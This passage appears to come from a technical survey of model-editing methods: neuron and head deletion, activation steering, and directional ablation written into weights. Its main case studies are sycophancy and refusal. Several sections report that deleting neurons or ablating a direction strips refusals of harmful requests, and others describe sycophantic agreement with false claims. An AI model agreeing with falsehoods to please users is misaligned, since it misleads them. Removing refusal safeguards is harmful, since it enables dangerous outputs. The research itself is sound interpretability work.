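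A milder version of this may occur in language models. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal improves performance. Removing the selected heads from SmolLM3, a small open model, raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%. Gains on three other tasks were between 1.3 and 2.4 points. The heads may have interfered with arithmetic the model could already do, but the search also chose the heads to suit the task. The first premise is most likely to hold when an edit deletes few rows and a simple rule picks them.

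### Which deletions can raise a behaviour

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and let S be the amount by which the model's score for replying "Yes" exceeds its score for "No". To a first approximation, each neuron adds its own term:

S = b + Σ_j c_j m_j

Here m_j is the neuron's activation, c_j measures how strongly its output column favours "Yes" over "No", and b covers everything outside the MLPs. Multiplying a neuron's output by a factor a changes S by (a − 1)c_j m_j. Deletion (a = 0) therefore raises S only if c_j m_j is negative, and amplification (a > 1) raises it only if c_j m_j is positive.

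For example, let b = 1 and let two neurons contribute +1 and −3. Then S = −1, and the model answers "No". Deleting the second neuron gives S = 2, so the answer becomes "Yes". Tripling the first neuron's output instead gives S = 1, which also produces "Yes". Deleting neurons can't raise S above 2 in this example, because no negative terms are left at that point, but amplifying the first neuron can raise S without limit.

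In this approximation the argument holds, since deletion can only uncover a preference that other terms already support. In real models, deletion is harder to separate from amplification. Suppose a layer rescales its input to length one. The vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), but if a deletion removes the second coordinate, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). The deletion has raised the first coordinate of the output from 0.6 to 1 without editing it directly. Later layers also compute their activations from the changed stream, so the other terms in the sum don't stay fixed.

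The formula also doesn't distinguish release from damage. If the −3 comes from a neuron that responds to false claims, one could describe deleting it as releasing a tendency to agree or as breaking a fact check, and the arithmetic would be the same.

### Neurons that oppose agreement

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, used a similar decomposition to look for neurons to delete. They ran each prompt in two versions, which for sycophancy meant one with a true premise and one with a false premise, and scored each neuron by c_j times the change in its activation. They then zeroed the output columns of the 50 highest-scoring neurons of the roughly 350,000 in Qwen3-4B.

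They tried this on eight behaviours, measuring the gap between the model's scores for two kinds of opening word. For sycophancy, deletion shrank the model's preference for "No" over "Yes" by 80%. For refusals of harmful requests, the gap shrank by 64%. Deletion had no effect on the other six, which included choice of language, recall of facts and use of step-by-step reasoning.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how training shaped each behaviour. A model trained only to predict text tends to go along with the user. Later training on human feedback opposes this tendency. In some models the opposition depends on a few MLP neurons, so deleting them lets the tendency return. Liu and colleagues call this an opposition circuit. In a routing circuit, attention heads determine, for example, which language the model uses, and the high-scoring neurons only respond to the result.

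Release also seems to occur in SmolLM3. Deleting the neurons that the method linked to code generation made the model produce more code. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons suppressed a habit from the model's original training.

But feedback training may not have created the suppressing neurons. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training, every weight change above their threshold was in attention. Training seems to have routed signals through existing neurons, which may have other uses that deletion would disrupt.

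### One edit with opposite effects

Results on Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model tested, show how hard it is to say what a deletion has installed. Deleting 10 neurons cut the rate at which the model corrected false premises from 51.5% to 0% on 200 prompts. By that measure, the deletion installed false agreement. Yet deleting 20 neurons from the same ranking cut the number of questions on which the model gave up a correct answer under pushback from 11 of 30 to 0, although with so few questions the true rate after deletion could still be as high as 10%.

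Liu and colleagues' explanation is that these neurons make the model doubt the preceding statement, which helps when that statement is a user's false claim but hurts when it is the model's own true one.

A simpler explanation is that the deletion makes the model more likely to start with "Yes". The ranking was based on the gap between "No" and "Yes", and the edited model opens with "Yes" in the published examples of both effects. It agrees that London is the capital of France, and it says it is sure when asked about a correct answer. A challenge such as "Did you get that wrong?", where "Yes" means giving in, would separate the two explanations. The results for Qwen3-4B count somewhat against the simpler one. Deleting 50 neurons lowered its capitulation rate from 60% to 16.7%, even though it kept hedging and never gave the smaller model's blunt "Yes, I am sure".

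The edit can also change the opening of a reply without changing the answer. The edited model first agrees that London is the capital of France, then writes that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. So a correction rate of 0% may not mean that the model endorsed all 200 falsehoods.

Refusals show the same pattern. Deletion changed the form of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests, usually from a stock refusal to a warning. Only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers. However, in a smaller test, the same paper counted 12 of 14 former refusals as compliance. The claim that deletion changes the format but not the decision therefore depends on how the replies are classified.

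### Available behaviours that deletion doesn't release

Qwen3-4B can write Chinese, but deleting up to 200 language neurons never made it answer an English prompt in Chinese. Liu and colleagues then took a vector pointing from common English words towards common Chinese characters and added it to the residual stream at layer 20. The model switched to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts.

So a model can be capable of a behaviour without any small set of neurons suppressing it. In terms of the formula, none of the tested deletions removed enough negative terms to produce Chinese, while adding a vector supplied a large positive term. But the vector switched the language cleanly in only three of 19 models, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of the failures to a lack of bilingual training.

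### Attention heads that signal an error

The clearest case of deletion installing sycophancy is in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, where Pandey silenced a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. The heads carry a signal that a statement is false, both when the model judges the statement on its own and when a user presses it to agree.

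This result supports the argument well. The unedited model already gave in more than a quarter of the time, and the edited one could still answer factual questions. But the deletion also caused damage, since an error signal no longer reached the parts of the model that use it. The deletion therefore both released an existing behaviour and damaged the model, though the damage was narrow and left a coherent tendency to agree.

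A model that gives a sycophantic answer may not still have an intact representation of the correct one. *When Truth Is Overridden* traces sycophancy to a late shift in which answer the model prefers, followed by a deeper change in its internal representations. If the representations themselves have changed, deleting whatever causes the late shift may not recover the correct answer.

### Turning the same component up and down

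If a component promotes a behaviour, deleting it should remove the behaviour and amplifying it should install it. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, reports both effects for sycophancy. The edits act on a singular direction of a weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as

W = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where the u_k are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v_k, and σ_1 is the largest of the non-negative numbers σ_k. Reducing σ_1 compresses the matrix's strongest direction, and setting it to zero deletes that direction. Row ablation likewise subtracts a single term: deleting row i subtracts e_i w_iᵀ, where w_i is the row and e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A singular direction usually spans many rows, so no deletion of whole rows will reproduce the edit.

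Compressing the dominant component of one MLP matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models. Amplifying that component raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. The component promotes sycophancy, so here deletion removes the behaviour and only amplification installs it. The edit failed in Mistral-7B-v0.3, where compliance is spread over many directions, as Noël had predicted from the weights.

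The reductions are more convincing than the increase. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, measures sycophancy with forced choices. If there are two options, a model that answers at random scores 50%. Random answering can't explain a drop of 77 points, which must end at 23% or lower, but it could explain a rise of 18 points from a low starting rate. The paper also finds that strong compression affects other capabilities, and proposes a way to estimate a safe dose from the weights.

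One MLP matrix is probably also not the only place to intervene. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* finds that intervening has the largest effect in heads that attend to the user's expressions of doubt.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled individual neurons up and down in six models. For each model, they collected 1,000 questions it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 it always got wrong, then trained a sparse classifier to distinguish the two sets by neuron activity. The classifier selected fewer than 0.1% of each model's MLP neurons. When choosing how many neurons to keep, they also checked that the model could still answer trivia questions with those neurons suppressed, which guards against some kinds of damage.

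They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 (deletion) to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to pushback and obey harmful instructions. Lower factors had the opposite effect. Noël's experiments showed the same pattern.

In Gemma-3-4B, however, sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes activations outside their normal range, in which case some of the change at high factors is damage. They also found that the same neurons could predict errors in the base models, before instruction tuning. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the relevant neurons predate the later training.

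### Replacing one answer with another

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, compared removing and installing directly, using ten factual concepts in 21 models. They estimated which direction in each layer's output favours a given answer, then edited up to 5% of the columns in the attention and MLP matrices. With u as the direction for the current answer and t as the direction for a new one, both of length one, the edits to a column w are

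ablate: w → w − αu(u·w)

steer: w → w + α‖w‖t

A swap applies the first edit to some columns and the second to others. The first edit has the same form as Astra's edit against repetition loops, and is an exact deletion only at α = 1. Cui and colleagues chose α from values between 0.25 and 8, so some of their ablations only shrink the component along u and others reverse it.

Across the 66 cases in which the unedited model gave the right answer, ablation succeeded in at most 61, steering in 28 and swapping in 23. This suggests that removing an answer is easier than installing one, but steering had to produce a particular new answer, while ablation only had to keep the old one out of a 16-token continuation. Before ablation, for example, Qwen2.5-3B placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France". Afterwards it wrote only "the 10th arrondissement", which counted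 as a success although nothing suggests that the model had lost the fact.

Random edits rarely had the same effect. For each edit, Cui and colleagues changed the same number of other columns by the same amount in a random direction. The average success rate over all settings was 30.8% for the chosen edits and 3.1% for the random ones. They drew only one random edit per case, but the gap is large.

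Some of these removals also installed a wrong answer. Asked which euro-using country lies between Austria and the Mediterranean, Mistral-7B answered "Italy". Halving the relevant component in 2% of the MLP columns changed the answer to "France". Presumably France was already a strong candidate. If that makes it a suppressed answer, then so is every runner-up, and the conclusion that deletion installs only suppressed behaviours is almost trivial unless "suppressed" means that some component specifically counteracts the behaviour, as Liu and colleagues claim for agreement.

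### A direction that removes more than it installs

Fine-tuning can add behaviour that a single direction fails to reproduce. In a small exploratory experiment, a researcher compared Qwen2.5-7B with a copy fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and took the average difference between their activations as a direction. Removing this direction from the fine-tuned copy raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size also lowered it, to 12. The real direction produced two clearly unsafe answers, compared with one for the random direction.

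The direction therefore carries part of the behaviour but can't install it. A multiple-choice score suggested otherwise, because the original model's preference for safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned copy raised safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, a much better result than removing the direction achieved. The samples are small and come from one fine-tuned copy, but because the scores and written answers disagreed, it is worth reading what an edited model writes before concluding that the edit installed a behaviour.

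### Damage that looks like a behaviour

Damaging a network can make it give predictable wrong answers instead of gibberish. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) covers networks trained to take a symbol at face value in one input format and to decode it first in another. Removing a few directions from the weights made the network treat both formats alike in four of five cases. In one result, it decoded symbols that it should have taken at face value and returned the same predictable wrong answer on 93% of the inputs tested.

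The network had lost the ability to choose between two procedures, but an observer who saw only those inputs might conclude that the deletion had installed a habit of decoding. A model that agrees with every claim after a deletion could have a similar fault.

Behaviours that start near 0% cause another problem, because almost any disturbance can only raise them. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) gives an example, using a measure of activity in a model whose output becomes its next input. An initial deletion left this measure at 0.181, near the bottom of its range, and deleting any of five further layers raised it significantly. At an earlier training checkpoint, where the measure started at 0.581, deleting one of those layers lowered it to 0.397 and deleting another raised it to 0.781. The apparent rule that deletion raises activity came largely from the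 low starting point.

Large deletions can also change a model's behaviour and break some of its text. After Liu and colleagues deleted 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B, the model no longer refused any of the 12 test prompts it had refused before, but around half of its new replies were degraded.

### Separating a released behaviour from damage

Suppose a deletion seems to have made a model agree with false claims. The deletion may have released a tendency to agree, or it may have damaged the model. A useful test compares cases in which these two explanations predict different results. Five checks would help to show whether the deletion released the tendency.

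| Check | If the deletion released agreement | If it caused general damage or a bias towards "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the factual question neutrally | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy may fall |
| Word a false claim so that agreeing means saying "No" | The model says "No" | The model says "Yes" or answers erratically |
| Delete random neurons until the output changes by a similar amount | False agreement stays about the same | False agreement may rise too |
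| Double the output of the chosen neurons | False agreement falls | A bias towards "Yes" also predicts a fall, but general damage doesn't |
| Delete the neurons a few at a time | Agreement rises while text quality holds | General damage lowers text quality as agreement rises, but a bias may not |

The second check could use a question such as "Paris isn't the capital of France, is it?" A model that agrees with the user says "No", while one that merely favours "Yes" gives the right answer. The test should also include true claims, because *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that genuine and sycophantic agreement can be changed separately.

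The random deletion in the third check has to be large enough to change the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction from a model's activations altered 42 of 50 completions but left the behaviour under study in place. This made it a much stronger control than a random edit that changed nothing. Liu and colleagues measured only score gaps after their random deletions and did not generate text with the edited models.

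Repeating the edit with a replacement value other than zero can show whether zero itself causes the effect. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing weights with the average of the whole matrix gave similar results to zeroing them, while row and column averages changed the generated text more. Using an average may not remove a suspected suppressor's effect, because a neuron that is active on almost every prompt would go on suppressing the behaviour at its average output.

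Pandey's result passes the first check, since factual accuracy held steady while sycophancy nearly tripled. Liu and colleagues' result for Qwen3.5-2B passes the fourth check, because deleting 10 neurons cut corrections of false premises to zero and doubling those neurons' output raised corrections from 52% to 88%. A general breakdown would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but a bias between "Yes" and "No" could, so the reworded claim is the more informative check for this model.

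## Activation steering during generation

Liu and colleagues' switch to Chinese showed that adding a vector can succeed where deletion fails. The basic operation changes an activation h while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

The steering vector v represents a behaviour, and the size of the number α sets how strongly v steers the model. A positive α steers the model towards the behaviour and a negative α steers it away, so in principle the same vector can install or remove the behaviour.

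Early work on language models computed a new vector for every query. Turner and colleagues' activation addition (2023) took a single vector from the difference between two contrasting prompts and reused it. Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (2024) averaged such differences over many pairs of examples. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) calls these methods constant steering because they apply the same change to every token they steer.

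*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described the wider field that includes steering. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides this field into representation reading, which finds concepts in a model's activations, and representation control, which modifies those activations. Steering involves both, since computing v is a form of reading and adding it is a form of control.

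### A fixed vector compared with a deleted row

The three-row matrix from earlier, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), shows how steering differs from deletion. For x = (1, 2), the output is (1, 2, 3). Adding the vector (0, 0, −3) gives (1, 2, 0), the same result as deleting the third row.

For x = (0, 1), the output is (0, 1, 1). Deleting the third row gives (0, 1, 0), but adding the same vector, (0, 0, −3), gives (0, 1, −2). Deleting the row always sets the third output to zero, whereas adding the vector subtracts 3 whatever the output was. If the third output measured the model's tendency to give in to objections, a vector large enough to stop it giving in to a forceful objection might also make it resist a mild objection that is correct.

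The overshoot also allows steering to install behaviours. No deletion can make the third output −2, so if a negative value there produces some other behaviour, only adding the vector can induce it.

### Building the vector

The most common recipe is the difference of means, which earlier gave a score for each neuron. Here it applies to the whole activation vector at one layer:

v = (mean of h on behaviour examples) − (mean of h on matched examples)

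For the two inputs used earlier to score rows, the output is (1, 2, 3) with the behaviour and (1, 0, 1) without it, so v = (0, 2, 2). Subtracting v from (1, 2, 3) gives (1, 0, 1), which deleting whole rows couldn't achieve. But subtracting v from (1, 0, 1) gives (1, −2, −1), which overshoots again.

The main alternative to the difference of means is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts whether the behaviour is present from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The weights then serve as the steering vector. However, a probe that detects the behaviour well can be a poor steering vector. Suppose an activation has the form (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the model is giving in and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly because the noise cancels. But giving in changes only the first coordinate, so the difference of means is close to (1,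 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also change the second coordinate.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. They steer with the rebuilding direction because the detecting direction may partly reflect other signals.

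Gradient descent can also find v directly. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only v so that adding it makes a set of desired replies more likely. This is a very small kind of fine-tuning, with 4,096 trainable numbers for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Choosing the layer, tokens, strength and heads

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites earlier work finding that steering vectors usually work best about halfway through a model, and it steers layer 32 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. It also trains vectors to act only on the prompt. The reply still changes because its tokens attend to the altered prompt tokens. Other methods steer only the last prompt token or every token of the reply.

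The best steering strength, α, varies between concepts and layers, so most studies tune it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. With every method, replies became less relevant to the user's instruction as the strength increased. Very strong steering can also make the text incoherent.

Steering can also target individual attention heads. Kenneth Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention (2023) trains a linear probe on each head, ranks the heads by probe accuracy and adds a vector to the outputs of the highest-ranked heads. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear probes with a nonlinear detector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods' top 48 heads barely overlap.

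Across several Llama and Qwen models, the new ranking of heads improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% relative to the older method. Zhan and colleagues also steered the heads they judged more relevant more strongly, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole gain.

### Steering sycophancy at the attention heads

The January 2026 paper *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compared three places to steer sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then received a mild objection such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The steering vectors were the weights of probes trained to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it kept its answer. The controls were random directions and a system prompt with instructions to stay truthful and not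 to agree blindly.

The table gives the flip rate as defined earlier, and accuracy as the share of all second answers that were correct.

| Intervention | Gemma flip rate | Gemma accuracy | Llama flip rate | Llama accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
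| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Llama's flips fell from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84, while Gemma's fell only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Steering along a random direction produced about a third of Llama's drop.

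Gemma's accuracy still rose by 11 points. On the same reconstruction, more than half of the gain came from questions Gemma had first answered wrongly. After the objection, the steered model corrected 29 of 74 wrong answers, compared with 19 of 78 before steering. So the vector may have done something more general than make Gemma resist pressure. Steering also didn't stop Gemma from sounding deferential. In one published example, the steered model tells the user they are "absolutely correct to question me" and apologises, then repeats its original, correct answer.

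Detecting sycophancy accurately in MLP outputs did not mean that steering them would reduce it. Probes on Gemma's MLP outputs identified sycophantic replies with up to 97.3% accuracy, yet steering those outputs slightly raised its flip rate. In Llama, steering four MLP layers lowered first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several MLP layers also often produced incoherent or repetitive text.

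Steering the heads helped less on other question sets. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it lowered Gemma's flip rate from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%. For Llama, this was no better than the system prompt (58.3%). On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma's rate barely changed, while Llama's fell from 53.4% to 46.7%.

Adding a truthfulness vector to Gemma raised the accuracy of both its first and second answers but hardly changed how often it gave in.

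### How the vector affects later layers

Once a vector enters the residual stream, every later module reads it. The algebra of an attention head suggests which route matters most. Suppose the same αv is present at every token, and ignore normalisation. If a_ts is the attention that token t pays to token s, the head's output becomes

W_O Σ_s a_ts W_V(h_s + αv) = W_O Σ_s a_ts W_V h_s + αW_O W_V v

The last term doesn't depend on the attention pattern, because the weights a_ts add up to one. The head passes on the same transformed copy of v wherever it attends.

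Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this route in three models, using refusal as the behaviour. They ran each model with the vector but kept part of its computation the same as in an unsteered run. Holding all attention scores fixed weakened the steering by 8.83% on average, while holding the value vectors fixed weakened it by 64%. Removing just the transformed copies of v from the value vectors weakened it by 47%, and removing v from the inputs to the MLPs weakened it by 45%. These effects overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

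Between 8% and 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues built three refusal vectors using different methods. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections.

These results cast some doubt on the suggestion in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that steering works by reducing the heads' attention to the user's objection. Adding a vector to a head's output can't change where that head attends at that step. It could change where heads in later layers attend, but that kind of effect mattered little for refusal, though sycophancy may work differently.

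### Why a vector works on some inputs and not others

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly responded. To investigate the cause, Braun (2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*) applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or personality trait.

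Braun found that one predictor of reliable steering was how closely the difference vectors from the training pairs aligned with each other. Suppose one behaviour has two training pairs that both give the difference (1, 0), while another behaviour's pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both behaviours get the same average vector, (1, 0), but each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of 1 with that average in the first case and only 0.32 in the second.

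The other predictor was how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. If the two groups overlap heavily along v, moving an activation in that direction doesn't reliably take it from one group to the other. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Both measures come from the training activations, so a developer can check them before steering.

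Braun compared seven formats for the training prompts. They produced steering vectors with noticeably different directions but similar performance, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

### Steering and prompting on AxBench

Prompting is a simpler way to change a model's behaviour than steering. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare the two, along with fine-tuning. Using lists of 500 concepts, mostly topics or features of text, they tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each concept into answers to ordinary requests. Most of the steering methods used 144 training examples per concept.

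A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were the concept's presence, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concept, measured as the chance that it scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it.

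| Method | Detection | Steering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The difference of means detected concepts best, but its steering score was barely a quarter of the score for prompting. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well but steered even worse, as the noise example would suggest.

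Some of the gap comes from the test. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled sparse autoencoder features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each feature. With several of these tag sets, steering scored about the same as LoRA but still below prompting. They also found that the judge sometimes gave no credit to replies that matched the concept or came very close. They argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions.

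AxBench is also better evidence about inserting a topic than about removing a habit. Prompting a model to mention baseball more is easier than prompting it not to give in to the user. In the sycophancy experiment, the system prompt did not change Gemma's flip rate, which stayed at 40.7%. On TruthfulQA, steering the attention heads beat the system prompt in both models, but the difference was clear only in Llama.

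### Varying the push from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that constant steering loses to prompting partly because a prompt doesn't push every token equally. They ran the same reply through Llama-3.2-3B with and without a prompt asking for sycophancy and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token from the activation itself:

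h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Heyman and Vandeputte train w, b and v to imitate the effect of a prompt. They report that their best versions outperform earlier steering methods and compare well with prompting on AxBench. A formula like theirs can also avoid the overshoot in the matrix example. With α = 1, w = (0, 0, 1), b = 0 and v = (0, 0, −1), it turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0). Deleting the third row gives the same results whenever the third output isn't negative.

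Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, went further in May 2026 with flow-based steering. They trained a small network to read a description of a concept, along with the current activations, and decide which way to move each one. It moves them in N small steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · u(h_k, kT/N, c)

Here u is the network's output, c is the concept description and T sets the overall strength. If u were constant, the steps would add up to Tu, which is ordinary steering with α = T. But the movements for different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. Using one step instead of the usual three lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.837, so being able to change direction between steps also matters.

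On concepts it had never seen, the network scored 1.015 on AxBench for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. For Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. The lead on the smaller model is large, but the lead on the larger one is about the size of the error from testing only 100 concepts. The prompting scores also come from earlier papers that probably used different unseen concepts. On concepts from its training set, the network had a larger lead for Gemma-2-9B, with 1.185 against 1.075.

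The gain also requires much of the training and computation that steering usually avoids. The network for the smaller model has 97.6 million trainable parameters and was trained on about 16,000 concepts. Versions trained on 1,900 or fewer scored below prompting on unseen concepts. The method also made generation 52% slower on the smaller model and 39% slower on the larger one, while a fixed vector added almost no time.

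A broader comparison in October 2026 was less favourable to steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including those of Heyman and Vandeputte and of Jin and colleagues, on the same two Gemma models. They measured how well each method expressed the concept and what unwanted changes it caused in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other areas. Several methods expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had larger side effects overall. The concepts came from the same source as AxBench's, so this result too is mainly about inserting topics.

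### When steering is worth the trouble

A fixed vector has practical advantages that these scores don't capture. Building one by difference of means takes only a few hundred forward passes and no training. An operator can strengthen, reverse or switch off the vector between replies, which no permanent edit allows. It can also be combined with a prompt. Because the vector isn't part of the text, a user can't override it with a contrary instruction as directly as they could a system prompt.

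Activation steering requires finding a strength that works and checking it on many inputs, since a good average can hide failures. It also needs access to the model's activations every time the model runs, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. If a developer releases the weights without the code that adds the steering vector, users get the original behaviour back. Writing the vector into the weights avoids this problem but makes the change harder to adjust.

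## Representation edits written into the weights

Some activation edits can move into a model's weights without changing what they do. Suppose a matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx, and let d be a direction (a vector of length one) in the output space. Directional ablation removes the component of y along d:

y − d(d·y) = (I − ddᵀ)Wx

Here I is the identity matrix, and ddᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d. The result is the same whether the projection acts on y at run time or on W beforehand, so the edit can take the form of a new matrix:

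W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W = W − d(dᵀW)

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the same derivation and notes that the edited model needs no extra computation. The term d(dᵀW) is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and every row of W changes by a multiple of the same vector, dᵀW.

### Row deletion as a special case

If d is the coordinate axis e_i, then dᵀW is row i of W, and the edit sets that row to zero. Row ablation is therefore directional ablation along a coordinate axis.

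Ablating a general direction affects the three-row matrix from earlier differently than deleting a row does. Deleting the third row turned the output (1, 2, 3) into (1, 2, 0). The difference of means was (0, 2, 2), which points along d = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The output's component along d is 5/√2, so ablating d subtracts (0, 2.5, 2.5) from the output and gives (1, −0.5, 0.5). The edited matrix has rows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0).

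The edited matrix's second column is all zeros, so the output no longer depends on the second input. The behaviour example (1, 2) and the ordinary example (1, 0) differ only in that input, so both now produce (1, −0.5, 0.5). Deleting row 3 instead produces (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which a later layer can still distinguish.

Directional ablation doesn't restore the ordinary output, (1, 0, 1), because ordinary inputs also have a component along d, and the edit removes that too. Adding the constant (0, 0.5, 0.5) afterwards restores that component and gives (1, 0, 1) for both inputs. This is mean ablation applied to a direction, with the mean taken over ordinary inputs. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats ablation and vector addition as parts of one formula of this kind, and reports that ablation to zero made one RWKV-based model produce nonsense.

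The projection can also multiply the matrix on the right. With W(I − aaᵀ), the input's component along the direction a no longer affects the output, and choosing a = e_j sets column j to zero. An axis of the residual stream corresponds to one coordinate, while an axis in the space of MLP activations corresponds to one neuron, so zeroing a neuron's column of W_d is an edit of this form.

In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a row of an MLP down-projection matrix W_d changes 14,336 weights, while projecting out a general direction d changes nearly all of the matrix's 58.7 million, although both edits have rank one. The projection changes row i in proportion to the i-th coordinate of d, but those coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If neurons are meaningful units, the entries of dᵀW_d are more informative, because entry j measures how strongly neuron j writes along d.

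An edit can remove several directions at once. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and form the columns of a matrix D, the edit replaces the weight matrix W with (I − DDᵀ)W. ProFS, an edit designed to reduce toxicity, has this form.

### Adding instead of removing

Activation steering adds αv whatever the input is. No change to W alone can do this, since any matrix sends the zero vector to zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* therefore concludes that weights can't absorb a constant offset. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the same offset as a change of bias:

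b ← b + αv

These statements are compatible if "weights" means the entries of the matrix. As with permanent mean ablation, Llama would need a new parameter to hold the bias. A bias also acts at every token, so it can't reproduce a method that steers only the reply.

A rank-one change to a weight matrix, from W to W + baᵀ, changes the output for an input x by b times a·x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts fine-tuned weight changes into steering vectors. It has to fit each vector to a sample of inputs because a fixed vector can't vary with x.

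Some input-dependent steering still fits in the weights. *WAQS* (2026) steers along the gradient of a probe. A linear probe has a constant gradient, but the gradient of a quadratic probe has the form Ah + c, which gives

h + α(Ah + c) = (I + αA)h + αc

An affine representation edit can be written into the weights by multiplying W by I + αA and including αc in the bias. Heyman and Vandeputte's steering strength contains max(0, ·), which is nonlinear, so no single matrix and bias can reproduce their steering.

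Directional ablation also has an opposite, amplification:

W′ = (I + βddᵀ)W

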